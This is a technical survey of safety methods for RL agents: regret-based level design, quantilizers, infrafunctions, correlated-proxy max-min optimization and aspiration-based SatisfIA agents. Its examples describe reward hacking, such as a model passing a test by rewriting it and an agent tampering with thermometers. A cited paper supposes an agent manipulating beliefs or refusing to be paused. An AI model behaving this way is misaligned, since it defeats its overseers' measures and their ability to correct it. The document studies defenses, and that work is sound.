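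Regret-based training usually did better. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded when rare levels made up 1 percent of the total, and some succeeded at lower shares. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret, was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, including one in 100,000. The weaker methods failed when rare levels were too scarce, because the adversary can't keep a level it seldom or never finds.

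Regret-based training got better results but took more computing time. A run in the two cheese tasks took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for ordinary training, because estimating regret requires extra play. The researchers therefore trained ordinary agents for up to 7.5 times as many steps in Cheese on a Dish. At a share of 0.1 percent, the longer training gradually fixed the problem. At lower shares it helped less, and the agents remained less robust than agents trained with most of the regret-based methods for the original number of steps.

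In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training because the adversary estimated regret badly. With only three chests in a rare level, an agent that wastes time on keys is unlikely to reach a high score by chance. Suppose it could collect three chests but has never collected more than one, and usually collects one. The estimated regret is then zero, so the adversary has no incentive to choose that level. ACCEL's ability to alter levels seems to have made this worse by helping it pursue the wrong ones.

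The main results are averages, and even successful agents did not always meet a floor. When the researchers moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, some agents failed at certain positions. Ordinary training failed partly because of how the task was designed. In Cheese on a Dish, six channels of the agent's input showed the dish and only one showed the cheese. When a single channel showed the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust too.

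Even when training contained no rare levels, a version of ACCEL that could move the cheese anywhere taught the mouse the right goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect regret-based training to improve as AI systems become more capable, since a more capable adversary should be better at finding or building rare levels. But this version worked because its designers let it change the feature that mattered, the cheese's position.

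### Why the worst score isn't enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show why an adversary that looks for the lowest score, instead of the highest regret, can fail to find the mazes where the mouse ignores the cheese. A single maze with unreachable cheese reduces every policy's worst score to zero, so maximin gives no reason to prefer a mouse that looks for cheese to one that runs to the corner. But the corner-seeking mouse has high regret in any solvable maze where it misses the cheese, so minimax regret rules it out.

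Their experiments confirmed the problem. In most training mixes, about 80 percent of the levels in the score-minimizing adversary's collection were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of the ordinary levels it drew from. Agents trained with this adversary performed badly even when the cheese was in the corner. The researchers think this is mainly because the adversary found levels where the agent never earned any reward and so had nothing to learn from. The regret-based adversaries, by contrast, quickly discarded mazes with unreachable cheese.

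An absolute floor would work here if designers could remove the unsolvable mazes. Each additional step reduces the reward for finding the cheese by 0.1 percent, and no route in these mazes takes more than 128 steps. A mouse that takes the shortest route therefore scores at least 0.88 in any solvable maze, so a floor of 0.88 would be feasible. A mouse that ran to an empty corner would fail it. A simple algorithm can identify unsolvable mazes, but designers may not know which cases are impossible in a task such as writing software. A relative floor doesn't require them to set a single score that is achievable in every environment.

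### From mazes to language models

Later research, such as *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), has concentrated on estimating regret more accurately. That paper also restates the main theoretical attraction of minimax regret, which is that the agent can solve every solvable level if the rewards meet certain conditions and the agent and the adversary reach a point where neither can gain by changing strategy.

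Other researchers avoid regret altogether. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that calculating exact regret in a complex environment would require the best policy, which is what training is meant to find. It instead selects levels by learnability, preferring those that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. This may build skills well, but it could fail to expose a wrong goal. A mouse that always runs to the corner never solves a maze where its route misses the cheese, so that maze has low learnability and high regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues published their results, nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

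Language models have made it easier to create varied environments. *COvolve* (2026) uses them to write both the policies and the environments, which compete in a zero-sum game. The paper gives a simple example of an adversary that picks the level where the policy scores lowest. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, this kind of adversary filled its collection with unsolvable mazes.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of ways to train language models that reason at length, describes how regret removes the adversary's incentive to set impossible problems. In the two-agent method of Dennis and colleagues, the adversary is rewarded for the gap between the agents' scores, and an impossible problem leaves no gap.

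That protection depends on a score that models can't raise by cheating. In the number game of Khalifa and colleagues, a model could pass the test by rewriting it. If the adversary in such a game wrote a puzzle with no solution, an honest model would score 0 and a cheating model would score 1. The puzzle would have the highest possible regret, and training on it would reward the honest model for learning to cheat.

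## Planning for the worst reading of the designer's wishes

A designer who doesn't trust the proxy reward can treat the true reward as one more unknown. Each environment then includes a reward function as well as facts about the world, and the performance floor has to hold for every reward function that fits the evidence about what the designer wants.

No floor is feasible without some evidence about the true reward, because every policy the agent might choose scores terribly under some imaginable reward function. Researchers usually get this evidence from a reference policy, a known, acceptable way of behaving. They assume that the proxy is a fair guide to the true reward while the agent behaves that way, and they plan for the worst when it behaves differently.

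### Quantilizers

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by their expected utility according to the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes the result as a compromise between a human and an expected-utility maximizer. A maximizer given the task of making money on the stock market might cause a crash along the way, but a quantilizer probably wouldn't, because human traders seldom do anything that would cause one.

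Let γ(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and let c(a) be a hidden cost, zero or more, that the proxy leaves out. The quantilizer picks only from the top fraction q, so it takes each action there with probability γ(a)/q and all other actions with probability zero. Its expected hidden cost is therefore

$$\sum_{a \,\in\, \text{top } q} \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{a}\gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

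The sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of acting like the trusted person. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times as high with q = 0.1, and at most 100 times as high with q = 0.01. Suppose the trusted person is a trader with a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking an action that causes a hidden loss of $1 million, for an expected cost of $100. The quantilizer's expected cost is then at most $1,000 with q = 0.1 and $10,000 with q = 0.01. A maximizer might take the disastrous action every time, losing $1 million each time.

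MIRI adds that quantilizing is the best strategy with this guarantee. The guarantee has to hold even if a single action carries all the hidden cost, so the agent can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. The agent gets the most expected utility within that limit by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as it allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

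The same limit applies to success. If a person would solve some problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 solves it at most once in 100,000. For the quantilizer to solve it half the time, q would have to be 0.000002 or less, and hidden costs could then rise by a factor of 500,000.

Repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. An agent that quantilizes three decisions separately, each with q = 0.1, can make a particular sequence of actions 1,000 times as likely as the trusted person would. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions by assuming that costs are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm. LessWrong's *Quantilization* still describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

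### Infrafunctions

An expected-utility maximizer has no reason to randomize, because a mixture of options is never better than the best option in it. An agent that quantilizes but judges itself by expected utility would therefore have an incentive to rewrite itself as a maximizer. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a post by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor, describes a kind of agent without this incentive.

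The post borrows from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of worst-case planning over uncertain environments, and applies the same mathematics to uncertain utilities. An infrafunction is a concave way of scoring lotteries, meaning that a mixture of two lotteries scores at least as high as the weighted average of their separate scores. The main theorem shows that, under a continuity condition, every such scoring rule F amounts to taking the worst case over a set 𝒱 of utility functions:

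$$F(P) = \min_{V \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}_P[V]$$

On a graph, a hill-shaped curve is the lower edge of all the straight lines that touch it from above. Each line represents the expected value of one utility function, so the height of the curve at any point is the lowest of those expected values.

Quantilizers are a special case. Suppose the agent has a proxy utility U and knows only that the true utility V differs from it by at most ε on average, over actions drawn from the trusted distribution. The worst case for a lottery P is then

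$$\mathbb{E}_P[U] - \varepsilon \max_a \frac{P(a)}{\gamma(a)}$$

For example, a firm's trusted buyer might be equally likely to choose any of ten purchasing plans, with proxy scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100. If ε is 8, all ten scores could be off by 8, or a single plan could be overrated by 80.

| The agent picks at random from | Average proxy score | Largest hidden loss | Guaranteed score |
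|---|---|---|---|
| The best plan only | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| The best two | 95 | 40 | 55 |
| The best four | 85 | 20 | 65 |
| All ten | 55 | 8 | 47 |

The agent gets the best guarantee by choosing at random among the top four plans, so it acts as a quantilizer with q = 0.4. It has no incentive to stop randomizing, since settling on one plan would lower its guaranteed score. If ε were below 1, it would take the top plan.

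The agent behaves differently under other assumptions about the error. If it knows a limit on the average squared error, large isolated errors are less of a threat and it can favor the best plans more. With a cutoff of 60, it would choose the plans scoring 70, 80, 90 and 100 in the proportions 1:2:3:4. If no single error can exceed a fixed limit, it takes the best plan in the trusted set.

Worst-case agents can also abandon their plans when they learn something, as the earlier urn example showed. Diffractor proves that an infrafunction can be updated in a way that avoids this. After the agent observes something, the update gives each utility function credit for how well the agent's policy would have scored on it in situations that didn't arise. The agent then concentrates on the functions on which it has scored badly. The drawback is that its choices depend on what it would have done in situations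 it knows are not real.

A commenter on the post argued that the assumption of a small average error hides most of the difficulty. A simple distribution over policies may not separate ordinary policies from those that build a new optimizer. The optimizer-building policies could then fill the top fraction, and because they might do enormous damage, the average error would not be small. The commenter also warned that an agent applying an infrafunction to whole histories of the world has an incentive to stop people from taking the world somewhere unfamiliar, since some utility function in the set may assign that outcome a very low value.

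### Does worst-case planning suit value learning?

In value learning, an AI system starts out unsure what people want and learns from evidence. Worst-case planning can seem a poor fit for this, because an agent that always assumes the worst reading of their wishes may have no reason to learn more.

Whether a worst-case agent seeks evidence about its designer's wishes depends on how far it trusts that evidence. Suppose a user wants either a short report or a thorough one, and the right kind scores 10 and the wrong kind 0. By flipping a coin, the agent guarantees an expected score of 5 whichever the user wants. If asking the user lowers the score by 1 and the agent is certain the answer will be right, asking guarantees 9, so the agent asks. But if it thinks the answer might be no better than a coin flip, asking guarantees only 4, so it doesn't ask. An expected-utility maximizer that thought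 both kinds equally likely would ask if it saw more than a 20 percent chance that the answer was reliable.

Another objection is that people need to be able to check what the system has learned. The utility function that makes a worst-case agent behave well may look strange to them, because it must compensate for the agent's pessimism. One reply is that the system should learn how people rank uncertain prospects as well as certain outcomes. If those rankings fit expected utility, they determine the utility function except for its scale and zero point, so the result should look familiar. But a worst-case agent with that utility function may act differently from the people it learned from.

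Diffractor responds to doubts about the worst case by noting that infrafunctions include milder rules, such as the geometric mean of several utility functions. An option that scores 9 on one reading and 4 on another has a geometric mean of 6, so it beats an option that scores 5 on both, although its worst score is lower. Mathematically, this rule is still a worst case over some set of utility functions, but Diffractor doesn't know which set. It is certainly not just the two readings the designer had in mind, so the response supports infrafunctions more than planning for the worst reading.

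### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) bring the reference policy into reinforcement learning. They argue that designers choose a proxy with typical behavior in mind. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because faster traffic usually means shorter trips when people drive normally.

Their definition requires a proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy yields less true reward than the reference policy earns. The reference policy's score is therefore the threshold for acceptable behavior. The proxy and the true reward may differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy rarely or never enters.

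To prevent hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the agent for departing from the reference policy. Developers who train language models on human feedback already do this, but they usually penalize changes in the probabilities of actions. Small changes in action can lead to very different situations, as when a driver steers slightly too far to the right and leaves the road. The new method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), instead compares occupancy measures, which record how much of its time a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later times counting for less. Writing μ for these measures and R̂ for the proxy reward, ORPO solves

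$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat R] - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1$$

The chi-squared term is zero if the two policies behave identically, and it grows quickly if the agent often does what the reference policy did rarely. Spending 10 percent of its time on something that took up 0.1 percent of the reference policy's time adds about 10 to the term. In all their test environments, the researchers got a higher true reward by penalizing changes in occupancy than by penalizing changes in action probabilities.

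### The worst reward that fits the evidence

ORPO still optimizes a single proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead have the agent plan for the worst reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r. They rescale every reward function so that it averages 0 under the reference policy, with a standard deviation of 1. The set of candidates and the objective are then

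$$\mathcal{R} = \left\{R : \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R]=0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R^2]=1,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[R\hat R]=r\right\}, \qquad \max_\pi \min_{R\in\mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]$$

The inner minimization has an exact solution, so the agent doesn't have to search for the worst reward function. If x is the policy's average proxy reward after rescaling, its worst-case score is

$$r\,x - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - x^2}$$

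This follows from splitting each candidate reward into r times the proxy and a remainder uncorrelated with the proxy. An imagined adversary can choose only the remainder, and it does the most harm by making the remainder low wherever the agent spends more time than the proxy alone would justify. The chi-squared term measures the whole change in behavior and x² measures the part that follows the proxy, so the adversary can exploit the difference between them.

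Suppose the reference policy takes four actions equally often, the proxy reward is 1 for two of them and −1 for the others, and r is 0.6. An agent that always takes the same high-reward action has x = 1 and χ² = 3, so its worst-case score is about −0.53. An agent that divides its time equally between the two high-reward actions earns the same proxy reward, so x is still 1, but its χ² is 1 and its worst-case score is 0.6. The second agent is safer because the adversary can't make both actions bad without breaking the correlation, and a quantilizer is safer for the same reason.

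ORPO would penalize the second agent too, because its penalty covers the whole change in behavior. The max-min penalty also weighs far more than ORPO's when the proxy is poor. Its weight relative to the proxy reward is about 0.5 when r is 0.9 and about 10 when r is 0.1, whereas ORPO's weight, on the same rescaled proxy, never exceeds 1.

Theorem 1 in the paper states that a policy's true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least the worst-case score above, measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy. This follows because the true reward is assumed to be one of the candidates, so the agent can't do worse on it than on the worst candidate. A designer can therefore set a floor of zero, which requires the agent to do at least as well as the reference policy on every candidate. This floor is always feasible because the reference policy meets it. But the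 guarantee fails if the true correlation is lower than the designer assumed and the agent has relied on the higher figure.

### Where the reference policy never goes

Every condition that defines the set constrains an average over the reference policy's behavior. A situation that the reference policy never enters has no weight in those averages, so a reward function can have any value there and still belong to the set. Even if the agent has only a one-in-a-million chance of entering such a situation, the adversary can assign it a reward low enough to outweigh everything else.

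A strict worst-case planner therefore takes only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes, and Theorem 1 covers only policies restricted in this way. The restriction prevents unfamiliar kinds of reward hacking, but it also rules out good actions the reference policy never takes. If the trusted buyer never used a certain supplier, the agent can't use it either, however good it is.

The rule is hard to enforce in practice because both methods need to know how much more often the new policy visits each situation than the reference policy does. In large environments, a neural network called a discriminator estimates this by learning to tell the two policies' records apart. In the original ORPO code, the discriminator barely learned, and its error in the traffic task stayed at about 1.4, the same as guessing. Liu and colleagues trained it for longer and brought the error below 0.2, but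 this raised training time from 5 hours to 10 in the traffic task and from 7 to 37 in a medical one.

### Results in five settings

The researchers tested the method in five settings that others had used to study reward hacking. The agents trained only on the proxy.

| Setting | Proxy reward | True reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: self-driving cars merge onto a highway | Speed, smooth acceleration, distance between cars | Commute time instead of speed | Imitates a standard model of human driving |
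| Pandemic: the agent sets lockdown levels | Infections, strictness and stability of rules | Adds political cost | Imitates realistic and hand-written policies |
| Glucose: the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient | Expected cost to the patient | Health risk | Imitates a clinically tuned controller |
| Tomato: the agent waters plants on a grid | Watered plants, plus a large bonus at a sprinkler | Watered plants | An existing policy with 10% random actions |
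| Language model: the agent answers prompts | Score from a model with 70 million parameters | Score from a model with 8 billion | The model before reward training |

The next table gives the true reward in each setting's own units and the worst-case score in rescaled units. The worst-case scores leave out situations the reference policy never entered. "Retrained ORPO" is ORPO with the better discriminator, which the language-model task doesn't need.

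| Setting | Reference, true | ORPO, true | Retrained ORPO, true | Max-min, true | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
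| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min policy earned more true reward than the reference policy in all five settings. ORPO did so in four but earned less than the reference policy in Pandemic, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

Robustness reduced performance elsewhere. The max-min policy's improvement over the reference policy was about 25 percent smaller than ORPO's in Traffic, 27 percent smaller in Tomato and 35 percent smaller for the language model. The comparison favors ORPO somewhat, because its developers' procedure uses the true reward to set the strength of the penalty, which a real designer couldn't do.

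In Pandemic and Glucose, retrained ORPO earned almost as much true reward as the max-min policy, so the better discriminator explains nearly all of max-min's advantage in true reward. The new objective made a much larger difference to the worst-case score in both settings. In Pandemic, that score was about −4.5 million for retrained ORPO and −63 for max-min.

However, all the worst-case scores are negative, while the reference policy scores exactly zero under every reward function in the set. None of the max-min policies met this floor of zero, so Theorem 1 did not guarantee an improvement in any setting, even though the true reward improved in all of them. A perfect solution to the max-min problem would have scored at least zero, because the agent could always have copied the reference policy. Evidently, either the training fell short of that solution or the worst-case estimates were poor.

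The worst-case scores leave out unfamiliar situations, meaning those the reference policy never reached, but these matter too. In Traffic, ORPO spent about 0.04 percent of its time in unfamiliar situations, and the max-min policy spent none. In Tomato, the max-min policy spent about 0.001 percent of its time in them, so its strict worst case has no lower limit. Retrained ORPO spent three times as long in them but had a better worst-case score in familiar situations, −1.09 against the max-min policy's −1.37. On these figures, the max-min policy is more robust overall only if an unfamiliar situation could have a rescaled reward below about −13,500. The researchers found no unfamiliar situations in Pandemic or Glucose, but they suspect the discriminator may have missed some.

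### Choosing the correlation

The results also depend heavily on r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, and reported the true rewards for every setting except the language model. The max-min policy beat the reference policy in only 13 of these 36 runs. It won only at 0.3 and 0.4 in Traffic, and only at 0.7 and above in Pandemic. If r is too low, the agent prepares for implausible reward functions, and if it is too high, the agent relies too much on the proxy.

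The researchers chose the value of r that gave the best worst-case score, which doesn't require the true reward. This led to one of the 13 successful runs in each of the four settings. A designer could also have people score a sample of the reference policy's behavior and estimate r from those scores. With 100 independent examples and a measured correlation of 0.5, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. In Traffic, the max-min policy already did worse than the reference policy at r = 0.5. The paper also suggests minimizing the largest regret across possible values of r, but doesn't test this.

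### What linear rewards buy and cost

To keep the adversary from choosing absurd rewards, Liu and colleagues also tried a version in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features. In Traffic, the features were speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The agent is given the features but not their weights, and it plans for the worst weights that fit the correlation.

This also limits the adversary in situations the reference policy never reached, if that policy's behavior is varied enough to constrain all the weights, because the same weights determine the reward everywhere. The designer can also inspect the worst-case weights. In Traffic, the adversary put most of its weight on the distance between cars, which suggests that the agent performed least reliably on that part of the reward.

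The linear max-min policy earned more true reward than the general one, −675 against −750 in Traffic and −9.90 against −11.01 in Pandemic. Its worst-case scores under linear rewards were 0.20 and 0.65, above the floor of zero. On the same test, the general policy scored −0.06 and −1.11, and ORPO scored −0.69 and −2.41.

These guarantees depend on having the right features. When the researchers let the adversary use features from the true reward that the agent had not trained on, the linear version's worst-case scores fell below the floor, to −0.12 in Traffic and −0.17 in Pandemic. Against an adversary that could choose any correlated reward, the linear version did far worse than the general version, scoring about −11,900 in Traffic. The researchers couldn't usefully apply it in the other three settings, because the rewards in Glucose and the language-model task each used a single feature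 and the reward in Tomato was hard to express as a sum of features. Designers of a general-purpose AI agent would face the same problem, since they would need a complete list of what people care about.

### How much the reference policy has to supply

In all these methods, the reference policy determines both which reward functions are plausible and how well the agent has to do. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) gives a reason to trust it. People who write a reward function may forget some possible failures, but they should at least remember the mistakes they often make themselves. The argument is weaker for rare mistakes, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could turn a disaster that happens once in 1,000 human attempts into one that happens once in ten.

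Someone also has to establish that the reference policy is safe. In the discussion of *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, one commenter pointed out that measuring this would mean running the policy many times, including its most dangerous behavior. Another suggested using records of what people do in a particular context. That works best for jobs that people already do. The agent would also have to learn an approximation of their behavior, and the approximation may be wrong in the rare cases that matter most.

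An agent can instead treat disagreement as a sign that the proxy is unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight when several value estimates disagree about an action or when human ratings of the action vary. In grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, with simulated human raters, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent. The method needs no reference policy and avoids the excessive caution that Singha finds in much worst-case training. But it assumes that the proxy's errors are larger where disagreement is greater, so it can miss mistakes that all the estimates and raters share.

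## Agents designed to reach a target range instead of a maximum

Quantilizers and worst-case planners limit how hard an agent pursues a score, but they still treat a higher score as better. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) leads a project called SatisfIA that tries to do without such a score. Its agents receive an aspiration, the researchers' term for an acceptable range for one or more measured quantities. PIK's *The SatisfIA project* gives the example of a climate-managing AI told to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, rather than to maximize a complicated function of temperature and GDP.

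### Why avoid an objective function

Heitzig's team thinks somebody will probably build very capable general-purpose AI, and doubts that anyone can write an objective that such a system could safely maximize. People have never agreed on what a good outcome is, and may not agree in time. Even if they did, the resulting objective might be too complicated to compute, or nobody might be able to check that the system follows it. *SatisfIA*, an early description of the project, argues that maximizing is inherently unsafe for a powerful agent unless its designers are certain they have exactly the right function.

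Like a performance floor, a target range usually leaves many acceptable policies, and the agent can use this freedom to pick a safer one.

PIK distinguishes aiming for a range from satisficing, in which more is still better but the agent stops early. A performance floor also sets no upper limit. An agent that has to buy at least 11 parts may buy 30, whereas a range of 11 to 13 rules that out, at least as an average. But a range doesn't make up for a bad measure, since an agent could keep the recorded temperature within limits by tampering with the thermometers.

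### How the agent keeps its target within reach

An earlier version, described in *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, learned by trial and error. It did well in simple problems that involved choosing repeatedly among a few options but fell short in more complex ones. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024, slightly corrected in 2025) instead gave the agent a model of its environment and an algorithm that uses the model to plan.

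The model lists the possible states, the actions, the probability of each next state, and how much each step adds to each measured quantity. The designer specifies which average totals are acceptable. These can involve several quantities at once. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The set of acceptable totals must be convex, meaning any weighted average of two acceptable totals is also acceptable.

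Before acting, the agent works backward from the end of the task to find which average totals are possible from each state and after each action. Dima and colleagues call these sets of possible averages "feasibility sets". For a single quantity, each set is an interval between the lowest and highest achievable averages. For several quantities, the sets can have complicated shapes, so the agent approximates them using a few "reference policies", one more than the number of quantities. It considers only the averages it could get by mixing these policies. With two quantities, these averages form a triangle with one policy at each corner. The reference policies only mark out what is possible, and following one of them might be dangerous.

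For every feasible target, there is a set of corner policies whose mixtures can reach it. Dima and colleagues have a procedure for finding such a set but couldn't prove how long it takes. In simulations with up to eight quantities, the average number of attempts stayed below twice the number of quantities plus one.

In each state, the agent then does the following:

1. It picks a candidate action by any method it likes. It shifts its current target just far enough to fit what is achievable after that action, and shrinks the target if it is too wide.
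2. If this moves the target, the agent also picks counteracting actions, whose targets lie in other directions. It randomizes among the candidates so that their targets average out to something within the original one, and gives the freely chosen action as much probability as possible.
3. After acting, it sees which state it has reached and works out a new target for the rest of the task.

Let T_s be the target in state s, T_a the target after choosing action a, and f the amount that a step adds to the total. The agent's choices have to satisfy two conditions:

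$$\sum_a p(a)\,T_a \subseteq T_s, \qquad \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[f(s,a,s') + T_{s'}\bigr] \subseteq T_a$$

The agent picks every new target from totals it can still achieve, so a target that is feasible at the start stays feasible. The two conditions keep the average of the later targets, taken over the agent's randomization and chance events, within the original target. If the model is right, the average total is therefore guaranteed to be acceptable.

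### Buying parts over two days

Suppose a firm wants its agent to buy 11 to 13 parts over two days. On the first day, the agent can order nothing, order 6 parts from a local supplier, buy a crate of 20, or place an overseas order that delivers either 10 parts or none, with equal probability. On the second day, it can buy any number of parts from 0 to 10. The last column of the table assumes that the agent buys an amount within its second-day target.

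| First-day choice | Achievable average total | Target after this choice | Second-day target | Total the firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–10 | 8–10 | 8–10 | 8–10 |
| Local order | 6–16 | 11–13 | 5–7 | 11–13 |
| Overseas order | 5–15 | 11–13 | 6–8 | 6–8 or 16–18 |
| Crate | 20–30 | 20–22 | 0–2 | 20–22 |

The local order doesn't require any shift. Six parts arrive, and the agent can buy 5, 6 or 7 more.

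If the agent's free choice is the crate, the target rises to 20–22. The agent might offset this with the option of ordering nothing, whose target is 8–10. It then buys the crate with a probability of 25 percent, because a quarter of 20–22 plus three quarters of 8–10 is 11–13. The average is acceptable, but the firm always ends up with too many parts or too few.

The overseas order has the same problem. The middle of the target, 12, is 70 percent of the way from 5 to 15, so the middle of the second-day target is 70 percent of the way from 0 to 10, which is 7. The second-day target is the same whether or not the parts arrive, so the firm gets about 17 parts or about 7. The two conditions would also allow the agent to buy 2 parts after a delivery and 10 otherwise, which would give the firm 12 or 10, for an average of 11. But the rule that Dima and colleagues use to pass the target on doesn't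 correct for luck in this way.

### Choosing among acceptable actions

Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for picking the candidate actions. If the model is imperfect, the agent can favor actions that help it learn more about its environment. It can also favor actions that keep the variance of the total low, which in the example would count against the overseas order. If it has a default policy, perhaps learned by watching people do similar tasks, it can try to stay close to that policy.

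Another criterion, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause chaos. It is the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability, that any policy could produce from a given state:

$$H(s) = \log \sum_a e^{H(s,a)}$$

Here H(s,a) is the highest entropy achievable after action a. If every action has only one possible outcome, H(s) is the logarithm of the number of possible futures. A state with eight possible futures has a disordering potential of 3 bits, and one with two has 1 bit. An agent that avoids states with high disordering potential should do less damage if something goes wrong.

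Simple versions of such criteria can cause the extreme behavior they are meant to discourage. Heitzig's team considered an agent that has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. When they penalized targets close to the limit of what was achievable, the agent picked the maximum on the first two days. When they penalized large daily changes instead, it waited four days and then had to pick the maximum. Neither penalty accounted for more than the next step, so the team turned to criteria that do, such as disordering potential.

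Strictly optimizing any of these criteria would turn the agent back into a maximizer, with an imperfect measure of safety as its objective. Disordering potential, for example, counts unpredictability from every source, including people. An agent that minimized it would have a reason to limit what people can do.

Dima and colleagues therefore advise against optimizing the safety criteria. They combine the criteria into a penalty ℓ(a) and choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(−βℓ(a)), where β determines how strongly the penalty affects the choice. If β is 1, an action with a penalty of 1 is 2.7 times as likely as one with a penalty of 2. If β is 10, it is about 22,000 times as likely, so the agent comes close to strictly minimizing the penalty.

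A low β is also risky when careless actions greatly outnumber careful ones. Suppose the agent can choose between one careful action with a penalty of 1 and 1,000 careless ones with a penalty of 2 each. It will be careless 99.7 percent of the time if β is 1, but only about 4 percent of the time if β is 10. Dima and colleagues argue, as others do for quantilizers, that an adequate action chosen at random is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This argument is convincing only if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones.

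### A guarantee for averages under one model

Unlike a performance floor, this guarantee covers only the average total in the one environment the model describes. If the overseas supplier delivers only one time in five, the average after an overseas order is 9 parts, not 12. An acceptable average can also include disastrous outcomes. Heitzig's team points out that an agent told to restore the preindustrial average temperature could, in principle, do so by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

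A designer who cares about individual runs can include success as a measured quantity, with a value of 1 if the total ends up in range and 0 otherwise, and set a minimum probability of success as the target. An overseas order can succeed at most half the time, because without a delivery the agent can't get more than 10 parts. If the firm required a 95 percent chance of 11 to 13 parts, the agent could order overseas at most one time in ten, provided it bought the right number locally the rest of the time. Dima and colleagues suggest this kind of target for provably safe AI, though the probability is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it.

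The method can produce a true performance floor when the environments differ only in how they score events, as when the designer is unsure of the true reward. The designer can treat each scoring rule as a separate quantity and set a target that requires an average of at least τ on each. The algorithm doesn't apply directly to environments that differ in how the world works, because it uses one set of probabilities for what happens next.

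The model must also be finite and acyclic, so the agent can never return to a state it has left. Designers can make a task with a time limit acyclic by counting the same situation at two different times as two states. The model's size is a more serious problem, because the agent's preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, and a realistic model of the world would have far too many to list. Dima and colleagues report that learning methods could approximate the necessary quantities, and that preliminary results with a single quantity are encouraging. But approximate feasibility sets would weaken the guarantee.

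### A return to objectives

More recent work in this line returns to an objective function. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an agent that tries to increase people's power to achieve a wide range of goals, without strictly maximizing it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds such a measure from each person's ability to reach each possible goal, combined across goals, people and time, and uses it as the agent's only reward.

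Heitzig's team had started from the premise that a powerful AI must not maximize any function of the state of the world. Soft maximization compromises on that premise and brings back some familiar risks. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* says that a softly maximizing agent should accept correction and ask for confirmation before making irreversible changes. But it might also manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused, if doing so increased total human power. The paper leaves open whether these effects are undesirable. It also warns that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, leading to a kind of wishful thinking.

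### Can language models stay within a range?

Heitzig's team wants the decision rule to be hard-coded and separate from the model of the world. Language-model agents instead usually receive a target in their instructions, and nothing guarantees that they will keep to it. One alternative is to control how the model generates its answers, as *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* does with its floor on harmlessness. That method beat the best earlier one for balancing several objectives by 22.3 percent in helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, but it still maximizes helpfulness.

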